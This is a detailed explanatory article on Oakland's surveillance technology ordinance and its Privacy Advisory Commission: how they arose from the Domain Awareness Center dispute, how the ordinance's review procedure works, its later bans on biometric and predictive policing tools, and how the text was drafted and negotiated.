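# Oakland's 2018 Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance and the Privacy Advisory Commission

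## The surveillance dispute that produced the commission

Oakland's Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance bars city departments from acquiring or using surveillance technology until the City Council approves it in public. A city might want such a law because police can otherwise obtain powerful tools with very little debate. The Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* describes a common pattern in which a vendor pitches a device to a department, a federal grant covers most of the cost, and officers start using it before local officials have seriously considered whether they should.

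The ordinance, part of Chapter 9.64 of the Oakland Municipal Code, defines surveillance technology as any software or device whose use, design or primary purpose is to collect or analyze information that could be linked to a person or group, with listed exemptions. A department that wants such a tool must write an impact report covering the tool's purpose, cost, risks and alternatives, and a use policy with enforceable rules on who may use it, for what, and what happens to the data. The Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of nine volunteers, reviews both documents and advises the council, which makes the decision. The department must then give the city an annual report for each tool the council approves.

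The commission predates the 2018 ordinance by more than two years, though some press accounts credit the ordinance with creating it. According to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018), the commission spent 18 months developing the law, which the council passed on second reading on May 15, 2018. The commission grew out of a dispute over a single project.

### The Domain Awareness Center

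The city and the Port of Oakland planned the Domain Awareness Center jointly. City staff first brought it to a council committee in June 2009, when federal stimulus money became available for port security. The plan originally aimed to network the sensors and cameras around the port, which the Department of Homeland Security counted among the seven U.S. maritime facilities at highest risk of a terrorist attack.

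By the summer of 2013, the plan covered the whole city. *Oakland Surveillance Center Progresses Amid Debate on Privacy, Data Collection*, Ali Winston's July story for the Center for Investigative Reporting, described a central map on which staff could call up police and fire dispatch data, video cameras, gunshot-detecting microphones, private alarms, Twitter feeds and license plate readers (cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles with the time and place). Another $2 million grant would add feeds from the state transportation department, the school district and the city's stadium and arena. According to city documents, the project would cost about $10.9 million in federal grants, of which $3.4 million had already been spent. *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork*, a resident's later account published by the ACLU of Northern California, also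 lists facial recognition software, more than 700 cameras in schools and public housing, and 300 terabytes of storage.

Residents learned of all this largely through a routine vote. The council had placed the $2 million grant on its consent calendar, the part of the agenda for uncontroversial business, a few weeks after newspapers widely reported Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency. Speakers objected that the center had no privacy guidelines and no limit on how long it could keep data. The city's information technology manager replied that staff would write guidelines over the following year. The council took the item off the consent calendar, postponed it to July 30, and accepted the grant that day.

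Opponents formed the Oakland Privacy Working Group and obtained city emails about the project. The East Bay Express, a local weekly, concluded from such records that city staff were interested in using the center to track political protesters and monitor large demonstrations, as quoted in Reason's *Oakland Using Expensive Surveillance System to Track Protesters*. Linda Lye, an ACLU lawyer who read the emails, was alarmed by how much they focused on protests. Officials had never listed monitoring protests among the center's purposes. In a city where the FBI had once monitored the Black Panthers, and where police and Occupy protesters had recently clashed, the emails damaged the project more than its cost or technology could have alone.

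The city had a serious case for the center. Renee Domingo, its director of emergency services, called it an "all-hazards system" for earthquakes, fires and crime as well as terrorism. Mayor Jean Quan (2014), in *An Open Letter to the Oakland community and the City Council*, argued that emergency crews needed shared, real-time information. She cited a police officer who died with ten residents in the 1991 hills fire, on a road blocked by abandoned cars. Better information about safe routes might have saved them. This argument supports using the center in disasters, but it does not explain why the center should run every day, without rules, on cameras across the city.

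In February 2014, staff asked the council to let them negotiate the next construction contract with Schneider Electric and, if those talks failed, sign with another vendor without further approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged the council in *Domain Awareness Center, Phase 2 Contract Award* (2014) to refuse and to stop any expansion beyond the port.

The council voted at its March 4, 2014 meeting, shortly after one in the morning. Mayor Quan had proposed that day to start with the port alone and leave out cameras on city streets. The council split four to four on a port-only version, and Quan broke the tie in its favor. As KQED's *Oakland Approves Scaled-Back Version of Disputed Surveillance Center* explains, most of the council members who voted no wanted privacy rules in place before any center went ahead, so the citywide plan had even less support than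 the five-to-four vote suggests.

Resolution 84869, the text that passed, approved a contract of up to $1.6 million but attached conditions. The center could operate only at the port. Staff had to remove 40 city traffic cameras, the gunshot detectors outside the port area, and police and fire records systems from the center. They could not share data with other agencies without a council-approved written agreement, or add new capabilities, including facial recognition, without the council's express consent. Before anyone switched the center on, an advisory body appointed by the council had to write a privacy and data retention policy.

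### The temporary committee and the thermal camera

That body, the Ad Hoc Privacy and Data Retention Policy Advisory Committee, met for more than a year. One of its leaders was Brian Hofer, a newcomer to local politics who had gone to a meeting of the Oakland Privacy Working Group after reading back issues of the East Bay Express. The committee had few models to copy and soon came to think its assignment was too small. Hofer later told Government Technology that "by our second meeting" the members knew the city needed a permanent body, because there would always be new technologies.

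The council adopted the committee's policy on June 2, 2015, as Resolution 85638. *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission*, a city staff report by Joe DeVries (2015), reproduces the full text. Staff could activate the center only for about forty listed kinds of event at the port. Most were emergencies, such as tsunami warnings, derailments and active shooters, though the list also included burglary and street racing. The system could record only "bookmarks," time-stamped excerpts that staff marked during a permitted use. To monitor speech, protest or other protected activity, staff needed reasonable suspicion of a crime and had to file a written justification within eight hours. A compliance officer would report publicly each year, and the council was to use that report to reconsider whether the center's benefits outweighed its financial cost and any harm to civil liberties. The 2018 ordinance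 applied the same test to every surveillance tool in the city.

The policy's enforcement provisions were weak. The committee wanted violations to be misdemeanors and injured people to be able to sue, but a resolution could not create such penalties. The council would first have had to pass an ordinance and negotiate with the employee unions. There was also little activity for the policy to govern. By January 2016, Hofer knew of no occasion on which anyone had used the center since the policy passed, and he told KQED that it "just sits dark."

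The DAC Ad Hoc Advisory Committee also made two recommendations of more lasting importance, a permanent committee to look at privacy across the whole city and a citywide surveillance technology ordinance as that committee's first task. The ad hoc committee's members voted unanimously for the ordinance. They reasoned that cities competing for federal grants sometimes fail to examine what they are buying, and then face a divisive argument in which rejecting the technology also means losing the money. They proposed to hold the debate before a department sought funding, have the council approve enforceable rules for each technology before its use, and require audits and public reports afterward.

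In the spring of 2015, the city sought to use a port security grant to buy a thermal imaging camera for the police air unit. These cameras form images from infrared radiation, so crews can see at night or through smoke. They can also reveal what goes on behind walls, and in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to point one at a private home. On April 21 the council authorized the purchase, prohibited the police and fire departments from storing what the camera picked up, and told the temporary committee to write a policy. Nine days later, the City of Oakland's *Supplemental Report on the DAC Privacy and Data Retention Policy* (2015), a staff report, cited the camera debate as a good example of what a standing committee could help with.

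The committee needed only two meetings, one with police staff present, because it could adapt the policy it had just written for the center. The council adopted the resulting policy on October 6, 2015. It permits nine uses, including hot pursuit, firefighting and searches for missing people. It also permits use at special events in public places. That category is surprisingly broad given the earlier dispute over protests, but the safeguard for protected activity applies there too. DeVries saw the speed of the work as proof that a standing body could write effective rules without hampering emergency crews. The process was an incomplete trial of the later procedure, because the council had agreed to buy the camera almost six months before it settled the rules.

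### The commission

Ordinance 13349 created the permanent body. The city council introduced it on January 5, 2016, and passed it on January 19 with no votes against, according to the signed text, the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015). The bylaws of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission also give January 19. A later staff report, DeVries's *Surveillance Ordinance* (2017), gives the adoption date as December 17, 2015, but that is the day the city clerk stamped the document as filed.

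The mayor appoints the nine members, and at least five council members must vote to confirm each one. Council members may suggest candidates, but only the mayor can appoint them. In practice, each member represents an elected office. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2016) lists one representative for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large council seat and one for the mayor. Members serve three-year terms without pay, and at least six must live in Oakland. Elected officials may not serve, nor may anyone with a financial interest in a business that sells surveillance equipment. The ordinance also lists backgrounds the city hoped to attract, including privacy law, police work with surveillance equipment, auditing, computer security and open government. The draft said that members "shall" represent these fields, but the council changed the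 word to "may."

The first commissioners fit the description fairly well. An excerpt from Cyrus Farivar's book *Habeas Data*, published by the San Francisco Public Press (2018), describes a Berkeley law professor, a former Oakland police officer, the 85-year-old founder of a Unix users' group, an immigrants' rights attorney and a young Muslim community organizer, with Hofer as chair. They met on the first Thursday of each month, and usually fewer residents attended than there were commissioners.

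The commission's powers are all advisory, so it cannot approve or block a purchase. It holds public meetings, reports each year on the city's use of surveillance equipment, analyzes pending legislation and recommends changes to the Domain Awareness Center or its policy. Its most consequential duty under the ordinance was to draft model legislation for the council, "including a Surveillance Equipment Usage Ordinance." The commission first met in July 2016 and started work on the draft in September.

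### The cell-site simulator

While it was drafting, the commission took on the cell-site simulator, a harder case than the thermal camera. The device, often called a Stingray after an early model, imitates a phone tower. Phones look for the strongest signal, so those nearby connect to it and send their identifying numbers. Police searching for one phone enter its number beforehand, and the software discards the rest. Officers then drive the device around, using the direction and strength of the signal to find the phone. With other software, the device can intercept calls and messages from every phone in range. In *Cell Site Simulator Policy*, a letter to the council, Hofer (2017) called it the most controversial device that municipal police were known to use.

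Oakland's police had owned a cell-site simulator since 2006, according to Oakland North's *Cell-site simulator policy approved by Oakland Privacy Commission* (2016), and the council had never approved it. Oakland North reports that the department stopped using it in October 2015, when California began to require a published privacy policy, but MuckRock's *Oakland Police and Alameda County District Attorney enter into five year cell...* reports that it was retired in 2013, after phone networks had adopted newer technology. The county district attorney then acquired a newer model, which Oakland could borrow only under a formal agreement. In 2016 the police withdrew that agreement from a council committee's agenda so that they could first strengthen its privacy protections, according to the East Bay Express' *Oakland Cell Phone Surveillance Vote Postponed to Improve Privacy Protections*.

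The review ran from August to October. Commissioners questioned police officials for three hours and postponed an expected vote because they were worried about intercepted communications and stored data. The police then submitted a draft that restricted the software, and the commission approved it unanimously on October 20. The council also approved it unanimously in February 2017.

The policy that Assistant Chief David Downing sent to the council in *Cell-Site Simulator Technology* (2016) allows officers to use the device to find missing or at-risk people and disaster victims, apprehend fugitives, and investigate cases that involve danger to someone's life or safety. Officers may not use it at crowd events or to collect the content of communications. They may gather the numbers of all phones in an area only in a mass casualty incident. The chief or assistant chief, or a lieutenant in an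 emergency, must approve each use, and the district attorney's office must also agree. Officers must delete the data at least daily, or every ten days during a search and rescue. They must log every use, and the department must report each year to the commission and a council committee.

Hofer, who had helped write the policy, called it the new "gold standard." His letter also lists "a warrant for each use," but the policy lets officers use the device first in an emergency and apply for a warrant within 48 hours. MuckRock praised the limits but could not tell whether the police would prevent interception by configuring the device or by deleting what it collected. When the police presented their first required annual report in February 2018, Hofer described it as the first known from any city on such a device, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Feb 1 2018 PAC Meeting Minutes*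 (2018).

Parking officials went through a similar review for a "smart parking" system in the fall of 2016, and the commission secured changes that better protected drivers' personal information. But Ordinance 13349 did not require any department to bring its plans to the commission. The police had brought the simulator when state law required them to publish a policy and they needed the council's consent to the county agreement. A department could still have started using a tool that raised neither issue without the commission seeing it. When the surveillance ordinance reached a council committee in May 2017, supporters presented it in Media Alliance's *Oakland Committee Voting on Ending Secret Surveillance* (2017) as a way to codify the informal framework that had produced the camera and simulator policies.

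## What the ordinance requires, step by step

The ordinance requires every city department to follow the review process that was informal in 2015 and 2016. The Oakland City Council set out the procedure in its *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018), which it amended in 2019 and 2021.

### What counts as surveillance technology

The ordinance defines surveillance technology broadly. It covers devices and programs that handle information such as sound, images, location, heat or smell, if that information could be linked to a person or group. The ordinance's definition of surveillance specifically includes people whose identity can be revealed by combining license plate data with another record.

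The ordinance lists many examples of surveillance technology, including cell-site simulators, license plate readers, gunshot detectors, thermal imaging, body-worn cameras, software that analyzes social media or a person's gait, and video cameras that transmit footage or allow remote access. It covers software as well as hardware, so a department that buys a program to identify people's movements in footage from cameras it already owns is acquiring a new surveillance technology.

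Most of the exemptions cover ordinary equipment, such as office computers and copiers, parking ticket devices, radios, email systems and medical equipment. Handheld cameras are exempt if they are manually operated and not designed for secret use. Binoculars and night vision goggles that cannot record or transmit are also exempt, as are unmodified mobile phones, police interview room cameras and police case management systems. An item loses its exemption once someone equips it with a surveillance function.

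The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) adds police records and dispatch systems to the exemptions, on the ground that they serve a core police function and pose no significant risk to civil liberties. These systems hold a great deal of information about people, and a tool that searches across them can still come under the ordinance. For example, CrimeTracer lets Oakland's police search arrest records, field contacts and service calls from many agencies at once. The police file an annual report on it, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

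### A request for cameras

Suppose Oakland's transportation department wants a federal grant for networked cameras at busy intersections. Staff could watch and record the video from an office, so the cameras are surveillance technology.

Before applying for the grant, staff must notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission. The chair puts the matter on the agenda for the next meeting, where staff explain why the city needs the money or the equipment. The commission can support the application, object, suggest changes or do nothing, but it cannot stop the department from applying. The early notice addresses the ad hoc committee's worry about federal grants by letting residents object to the cameras before the city has grant money to lose. Staff must give the same notice before they invite proposals from a vendor or another agency.

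The department then needs the council's approval before it accepts the grant, acquires the cameras, uses them or signs an agreement to share them or their data with an outside body. It also needs approval to acquire free equipment, or to use an approved tool for a new purpose or in a new location. For instance, if the council approved the cameras to count traffic, the department would need approval again before anyone used them to look for suspects. But since 2021, a department has been able to accept further grants for an approved technology without a new vote, as long as a use policy is in effect.

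Before the council votes, the department must explain in its impact report what the cameras do, why it wants them and roughly where they would go, with crime statistics for those places. The department must also give the full cost, including staff time, and disclose whether a vendor would store or handle the data. Staff must describe the alternatives they considered, including any that involve no technology, with the costs and benefits of each and the reason they found it inadequate. For the cameras, one alternative might be redesigned crossings. The report also covers how the technology has performed in other cities, including evidence that it worked and any known failures, unexpected costs or abuses.

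Staff must also assess whether the technology is discriminatory, biased by its algorithm or directed at particular viewpoints, and list specific safeguards. The wording of this item is awkward for a new purchase because it calls for an assessment of the "adopted use policy" and of how the city "used or deployed" the technology. At this stage, the city has not yet adopted a policy for the cameras or used them.

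The use policy must state which uses are permitted, what staff must do before each use, who may see the data, how long the city will keep it, and why that period is appropriate. It must also cover sharing with other departments and outside bodies, access for the public (including criminal defendants), training, audits, and enforceable penalties.

Such rules can be specific. In November 2025, for example, the Public Works Department brought the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission a revised policy for cameras at illegal dumping sites. The policy permits using the cameras only against illegal dumping. Staff place them according to a ranked list of the most frequent dumping sites, to keep personal opinion out of the choice, and may move a camera after 14 days without recorded dumping. Other provisions are looser. The department's director can order a camera to a site that is not on the list,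 and the vendor's technicians pull dumping data from the cameras every day.

The commission reviews both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the use policy. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's April *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists the same three options. If the commission wants changes, staff must present them to the council. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days of the date staff submit the documents, staff may go to the council without one.

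Under the 2018 text, staff had to provide the documents and the commission's recommendation at least 15 days before a public hearing. The 2021 amendments appear to have replaced this period with the notice rules of the Sunshine Ordinance, Oakland's open-government law. The amendments also bar staff from unreasonably delaying an item on its way to the council. The council must still decide at a public meeting.

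It can approve the cameras only after considering the commission's recommendation and making three findings:

- the benefits to the community outweigh the costs
- the proposal will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties
- no alternative that costs less, or affects those rights less, would be as effective

The finding about alternatives is the most demanding as written. The council may not approve the cameras if redesigned crossings would prevent as many crashes for less money. But it can reject a far less intrusive alternative that would work even slightly less well, and the ordinance leaves that comparison to the council's judgment. The ordinance also sets no method for weighing money or crime prevention against privacy.

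After approval, the city must keep the impact report and use policy public for as long as it uses the cameras. The City of Oakland's *Parking Enforcement* web page cites this duty and posts both documents for the license plate readers that parking officers use. New proposals still go to the commission and then to the council. *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 10/24/2026 (2)* (Yassin, 2026) reported that a police plan to launch drones from rooftops was on its way to the council after the commission approved its use policy.

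### Technology the city already had

The ordinance also covers tools that departments owned or used before it passed. Staff first had to give the commission a list of these tools, which the commission then ranked by their potential impact on civil liberties. Within 60 days of the ranking, staff had to begin submitting an impact report and a use policy for at least one tool a month, starting with the highest-ranked. At that minimum pace, submitting the documents for 24 tools would take two years, not counting review.

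The 2018 text left it unclear whether departments could keep using older tools while they waited. It set a firm limit only where the commission had missed its 90-day deadline. In that case, if the council did not approve the item within four meetings of the date it was first due for consideration, the city had to stop using the tool until the council acted.

The 2021 amendments kept that limit but added that older tools may stay in use until the council votes to approve or reject their policies. The two provisions are hard to reconcile when the council does not vote. The amendments also excuse a department from submitting another tool while the commission is reviewing one of its tools. This protects the nine volunteer commissioners from a backlog, but one slow review can now delay the department's other reviews while the unreviewed tools remain in use.

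The council also gave staff 180 days to return with ordinances that would write the existing policies for the Domain Awareness Center, the thermal camera and the cell-site simulator into the municipal code.

### Emergencies and large events

Staff may acquire or use surveillance technology without the council's approval in two situations. One is an emergency, which the ordinance calls "exigent circumstances." A law enforcement agency must believe in good faith that it needs the technology because someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, or because evidence about such a danger may soon be destroyed.

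The other is an event that attracts 10,000 or more people, has the potential to draw national media attention, and gives the city a reasonable basis to expect an emergency. The definition does not exclude political events, so a very large protest could qualify, even though the law grew partly out of fears about police monitoring of protesters.

The same conditions apply in both cases. Staff may use the technology only to respond to the emergency or event and must stop when it ends. They must dispose of any data not relevant to an ongoing investigation and report what they did at the commission's next meeting. They must return borrowed or newly acquired equipment within seven days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes first, unless the council approves the equipment through the normal procedure or grants an extension. The commission therefore learns of an emergency use only afterward.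 It can discuss the decision and advise the council, but it cannot reverse the decision.

### The annual report

Approval can be revisited. The annual report on the intersection cameras would state how staff used them, how much data the cameras collected, which outside bodies received data and under what legal standard, and which police areas had cameras. It would also cover complaints, audits, violations of the policy, data breaches, total cost and evidence of whether the cameras had achieved their purpose.

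Under the 2018 ordinance, the annual surveillance report was due by March 15. Under the 2021 text, it is due by April 30, or no later than a year after the council adopts the use policy, and the commission can extend the deadline once by up to 60 days. After reviewing the report, the commission can recommend that the council continue the technology, end its use or change the policy. The commission again has 90 days to make its recommendation, after which staff may go ahead without it.

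The council then weighs the benefits and costs again, as it did in its original decision. It must uphold that decision, keep the technology but require changes to the policy, or set the decision aside, in which case the city must stop using the technology. An ordinary city program, by contrast, can run for years without a vote on whether to continue it.

The commission and the council were still making these decisions in 2026. In June the commission voted five to none that the benefits of the police license plate readers outweighed their costs, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026). The City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* put before the council a single resolution on whether to keep each of eight police technologies. The ordinance does not forbid such bundling, although bundling leaves less room to debate each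 tool.

### Enforcement

Any person can sue over a violation of the ordinance or of a use policy and ask a court to order the city to comply. The plaintiff does not have to show that the city surveilled them, because the ordinance treats every violation as an injury. The plaintiff sues the city and the department responsible. If another government agency holds data that the city collected or shared unlawfully, the plaintiff can also sue that agency to have the data erased, to the extent other law allows.

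Only people whom the city unlawfully surveilled, or whose information it unlawfully obtained, kept or shared, can claim money. They can recover their actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. A 30-day violation would therefore bring at least $3,000. These sums are small for one person but could add up if a camera network recorded thousands of people. A plaintiff who wins either kind of suit also recovers court costs and reasonable attorneys' fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer when little money is at stake.

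Employees who violate the ordinance face consequences that may include retraining, suspension or dismissal, subject to due process and union agreements. The 2018 text contains no criminal penalty, and the city, rather than the employee, pays the damages.

The ordinance also bars the city from signing surveillance contracts that conflict with it, and voids conflicting terms in future contracts. These rules are aimed mainly at non-disclosure agreements, in which a city promises a vendor to keep a product secret. DeVries said in 2017 that such agreements could prevent open debate about a proposed technology. The city must publish its surveillance contracts to the extent the law permits, even if a contract promises secrecy.

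The ordinance protects city employees and job applicants from retaliation if they disclose a suspected violation in good faith. They can sue for damages and a court order if the city punishes them, and the city can discipline whoever retaliated. The city cited this protection and the ban on secrecy agreements when it called the ordinance the strongest of its kind in the country. Both provisions address a weakness in relying on lawsuits, since residents cannot challenge a device they don't know about.

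### Gaps in coverage

The council needs no special majority to reject the commission's advice. If it makes the three findings, it can approve a tool that every commissioner opposed.

The ordinance does not cover the Port of Oakland, even though the Domain Awareness Center began as a port project. According to DeVries, sections 701 and 706 of the City Charter give the Board of Port Commissioners exclusive control of the port, so the council's rules for city departments do not apply there. The ordinance also does not govern what county, state and federal agencies buy for themselves, because they are not city departments. However, Oakland's staff need the council's approval for a written agreement to use those agencies' equipment or data.

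The ordinance also allows anyone to give the police evidence from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation, and allows the police to receive it. For example, a shopkeeper can hand over camera footage of a robbery without a council vote. The limits of this exception are less clear. A standing agreement to share data needs approval, but the exception overrides the other rules in the same section, so the police could argue that it also covers regular deliveries of evidence.

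### The 2019 and 2021 amendments

Under the original ordinance, the council could approve facial recognition like any other surveillance technology. In July 2019 the council voted unanimously to ban it for all city employees. Police may not acquire the software or use it through another police agency, according to ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019). Oakland was the third U.S. city to pass such a ban, after San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts.

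In January 2021 the council extended the prohibition to two broader categories. One, biometric surveillance technology, includes facial recognition and other software that identifies people, or infers things such as their emotions, from bodily or behavioral characteristics observed at a distance. It covers recognizing people by their voice or walk, both live and in recordings. The council cited a U.S. military test of a laser that identifies people by their heartbeat from up to 200 meters away. Officers may still take fingerprints and palm prints by hand during an investigation or detention, because the police crime laboratory relies on biometric evidence to solve violent crimes.

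Predictive policing technology means algorithms that use existing data to forecast where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to be connected to it. The council objected that arrest data can reflect racist policing, so forecasts based on it may send officers back to the same neighborhoods. Maps that only display past crimes are still allowed.

For both categories, the ban covers the technology and any information that comes from it, and it overrides the rest of Chapter 9.64. The police therefore cannot use the general exception for outside evidence to request a facial recognition match from another agency. The council cannot approve a banned tool by making the usual three findings and would have to amend the ordinance first. Staff who receive banned information by accident do not violate the ordinance if they did not ask for it, they report the incident at the commission's next meeting,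 and they destroy the information immediately, unless the law requires them to keep it as evidence that could clear a suspect.

The text of these amendments has no ordinance number, but later accounts confirm its main provisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that the council passed the new bans unanimously and that they took effect immediately. EFF believed Oakland was the first city to ban government use of voice recognition.

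The amendments also require each annual report to identify the race of every person subject to the technology's use. Hofer, then the commission's chair, counted this among Oakland's firsts in a statement in KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech*. The data could show whether a tool affects some groups more than others, but collecting it may require the city to learn more about the people it watches. The commission can therefore waive the requirement if it finds that the burden on the city and the added intrusion outweigh the value of the data, and it must give its reasons in writing.

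Police quoted this clause as a current requirement in the CrimeTracer report that went to the Privacy Advisory Commission in November 2025. They asked for a waiver because officers had run 204,750 searches in 2024 and many of the records did not include a person's race.

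## How the text was drafted, changed and adopted

The Privacy Advisory Commission based its draft largely on two model laws by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The draft was harsher than the ordinance that passed, especially toward individual employees who broke the rules. City staff, police and unions all had a say in the penalties. The council adopted the law a year after one of its committees first approved the bill.

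### The two ACLU models

In November 2014 the ACLU's California affiliates began a statewide campaign with a model "Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance." They had studied 90 communities, and according to the ACLU of Southern California, only five had held a public debate each time they introduced a new surveillance technology. A week before the campaign began, Oakland's ad hoc committee had voted to recommend a similar law. Joe Simitian, a supervisor in nearby Santa Clara County, planned to introduce the model there, and in June 2016 the county became the first local government in the country to adopt such an ordinance.

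Later in 2016 the ACLU and partners such as the NAACP launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a national campaign with its own model bill. The first of the campaign's guiding principles, listed in the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2017), is that no agency should fund, acquire or use surveillance technology without the city council's express approval. The principles also allow cities to adapt the bill to local concerns.

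The wording of Oakland's drafts suggests that they drew on two ACLU texts, although supporters usually named Santa Clara County's law as the model, as in Media Alliance's *Oakland Committee Voting On Ending Secretive Surveillance* (2017). The title, the order of the main sections and the reporting deadlines match the ACLU of Northern California's *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance*. The preamble and the clauses on whistleblowers and secret contracts are much closer to the ACLU's CCOPS bill. Both preambles include a passage about governments using surveillance to "intimidate and oppress" particular groups.

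The ACLU has revised the CCOPS bill since 2016. Some provisions of the current version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), may be newer than Oakland's law. But the passages it shares with that law already appear in Oakland's draft of January 2017, so the commission probably took them from the original bill.

| | 2014 California model | CCOPS bill (2024 version) | Oakland's 2018 text |
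|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking funds | Council must approve first | Council must approve first | Staff notify the commission; council votes before the city accepts the money |
| Council's findings | Benefits outweigh costs; proposal safeguards rights | The same, plus no discriminatory use and no disparate impact on any group | The same as 2014, plus no cheaper or less harmful alternative would be as effective |
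| Existing technology | Use policy due in 90 days; use stops without approval 60 days after submission | Approval process starts within 120 days; use stops without approval 180 days after submission | At least one tool a month, riskiest first; automatic stop only if commission and council both miss their deadlines |
| Remedies | Court orders, attorneys' fees; misdemeanor with a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail, or both | Court orders, attorneys' fees, suppression of evidence; misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500 | Court orders, attorneys' fees, damages from the city; employee discipline |
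| Advisory body | None | Committee gives the council yearly guidance | Commission reviews every proposal |

Oakland's rule on funding is weaker than the rule in either ACLU model. Under the models, a department cannot apply for a grant until the council has held a hearing and agreed. In Oakland, a department can apply over the commission's objection, and the council might not vote until the money has been offered. This only partly solves the grant problem the ad hoc committee had described. The commission itself chose the weaker rule, which appears in its earliest surviving draft.

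In other respects, Oakland's ordinance goes further than either ACLU model. It requires the council to compare a tool with its alternatives, and it requires the impact report to cover those alternatives, the tool's record in other cities and a vendor's control of the data. It also gives people whom the city unlawfully surveilled a right to damages. The largest difference is that Oakland's commission examines each purchase before the council votes. The CCOPS committee does not do this, though it writes an annual assessment of which communities surveillance harms most.

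### The commission's draft

The commission worked on the bill with the police, the city attorney, the information technology department and the city administrator's office. It discussed the text at six monthly meetings and held a public hearing in January 2017.

One early version, the Oakland City Council's *The Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2016), is dated January 5, 2016. The year is evidently a misprint, because the commission first met in July 2016 and the draft leaves a blank for the number of a cell-site simulator policy "adopted xxxxxx, 2017." The City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission* web page lists a commission meeting on January 5, 2017.

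Outside experts at the January hearing praised the draft. They included Nuala O'Connor, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had been the first privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security, whose grants paid for the Domain Awareness Center. Catherine Crump, a privacy law expert at UC Berkeley, thought the law could have a nationwide effect, because it would show police agencies that secret purchases were a problem and public hearings the solution. Christina Sinha of Asian Americans Advancing Justice described the fear of spying among Muslim, Middle Eastern and South Asian Americans. The commission then approved the draft unanimously, as reported in the East Bay Express' *Oakland Privacy Commission Approves Surveillance Transparency and Oversight Law*.

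The commission kept working on the text until a special meeting on March 27. The March 27 version, the Oakland City Council's *The Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2017), is stricter than the January draft. The commission added tools that "analyze" information to the definition of surveillance technology and required impact reports to list any scores or algorithms a tool relied on. It also extended the penalties to violations of the city's three existing policies, which covered the Domain Awareness Center, the thermal camera and the cell-site simulator.

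Under those penalties, a person whom the city had unlawfully surveilled could sue the individual responsible for at least $1,000, plus punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. A willful, intentional or reckless violation was also a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $1,000. The 2014 model had included a jail term, but the commission had removed it.

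### Staff objections and the first committee vote

In April 2017 DeVries recommended that the council adopt the bill, but raised several problems with it. One was the workload for staff, who did not want to write reports and policies all at once for equipment the city had used for years with little controversy. The commission had already responded by letting departments work through their existing tools in order of priority.

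The damages clause was harder to settle. It applied to "any person" who used surveillance technology in violation of the ordinance or a policy, and DeVries pointed out that this could include an employee who merely filed a report late. Santa Clara County's law was a narrower model. It gave the county notice and a chance to correct a violation before anyone could sue, and it limited liability to "arbitrary and capricious" conduct.

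The draft also voided conflicting terms in contracts the city had already signed. Staff doubted that courts would always enforce this provision and proposed applying it only to future contracts. Because the penalties could affect working conditions, California's Meyers-Milias-Brown Act required the city to negotiate with its employee unions.

The city attorney's office rearranged the draft to fit the municipal code. DeVries said the new version made no substantive changes, but it left out a section directing courts to interpret the ordinance broadly. That section, which was never restored, could have helped a plaintiff in a dispute over whether a new device counted as surveillance technology.

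Supporters defended the penalties on general grounds. Hofer said that the city had to "impose penalties for misconduct" because unchecked surveillance endangered lives, and warned about the tools available to President Trump. Tracy Rosenberg of Media Alliance argued that surveillance fell hardest on people the government wanted to deport, imprison or label as terrorists. These are reasons to have a law with consequences, but they do not explain why a clerk should face a lawsuit over a late report.

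The council's Public Safety Committee approved the bill unanimously on May 9, 2017. EFF expected the full council to vote later that year.

### A year of bargaining and revision

The bill did not come to a vote in 2017, at first because of the unions. In *City of Berkeley*, a July memo to a Berkeley police oversight body, Hofer (2017) wrote that Oakland was negotiating with two public unions over the bill's penalties. The Privacy Advisory Commission cancelled its August, September and December meetings. Daily Kos' *Oakland Passes Toughest Surveillance Regulation Law in the Country*, a later account by supporters of the law, mentions consultations with the police and unions as well as "inevitable bureaucratic delays."

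The police were still seeking major changes in January 2018. The Privacy Advisory Commission's agenda for that month includes a copy of the bill with proposed edits explained in the margins. The police considered the definition of surveillance technology far too broad. Under their version, a device that needed no warrant or similar authorization would count only if it could record the public indiscriminately and without their knowledge, and if staff could operate and monitor it remotely and wirelessly. The police listed ShotSpotter, the city's gunshot detection system, as outside this definition.

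They also wanted to drop the record of other cities' experience from the impact report, because other agencies had no duty to share it. They wanted to drop data sharing from the annual report, writing that they could not track information once it entered a database shared with other agencies. The objection was practical, but residents had good reason to want that risk reported.

The police lost most of these arguments. The 2018 text lists gunshot detectors as surveillance technology and keeps both reporting duties. Its definition is also broader than the commission's 2017 version, which covered electronic devices and systems. The final definition begins with "any software" and adds a list of examples.

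On other points the police got at least part of what they wanted:

- The annual report shows where a tool was used by police area rather than by census tract. The police had argued that figures for each council district, another option, would politicize the data.
- Departments may describe locations in general terms, because precise ones could expose an investigation or a vehicle carrying a cell-site simulator.
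- Use policies need not include training materials.
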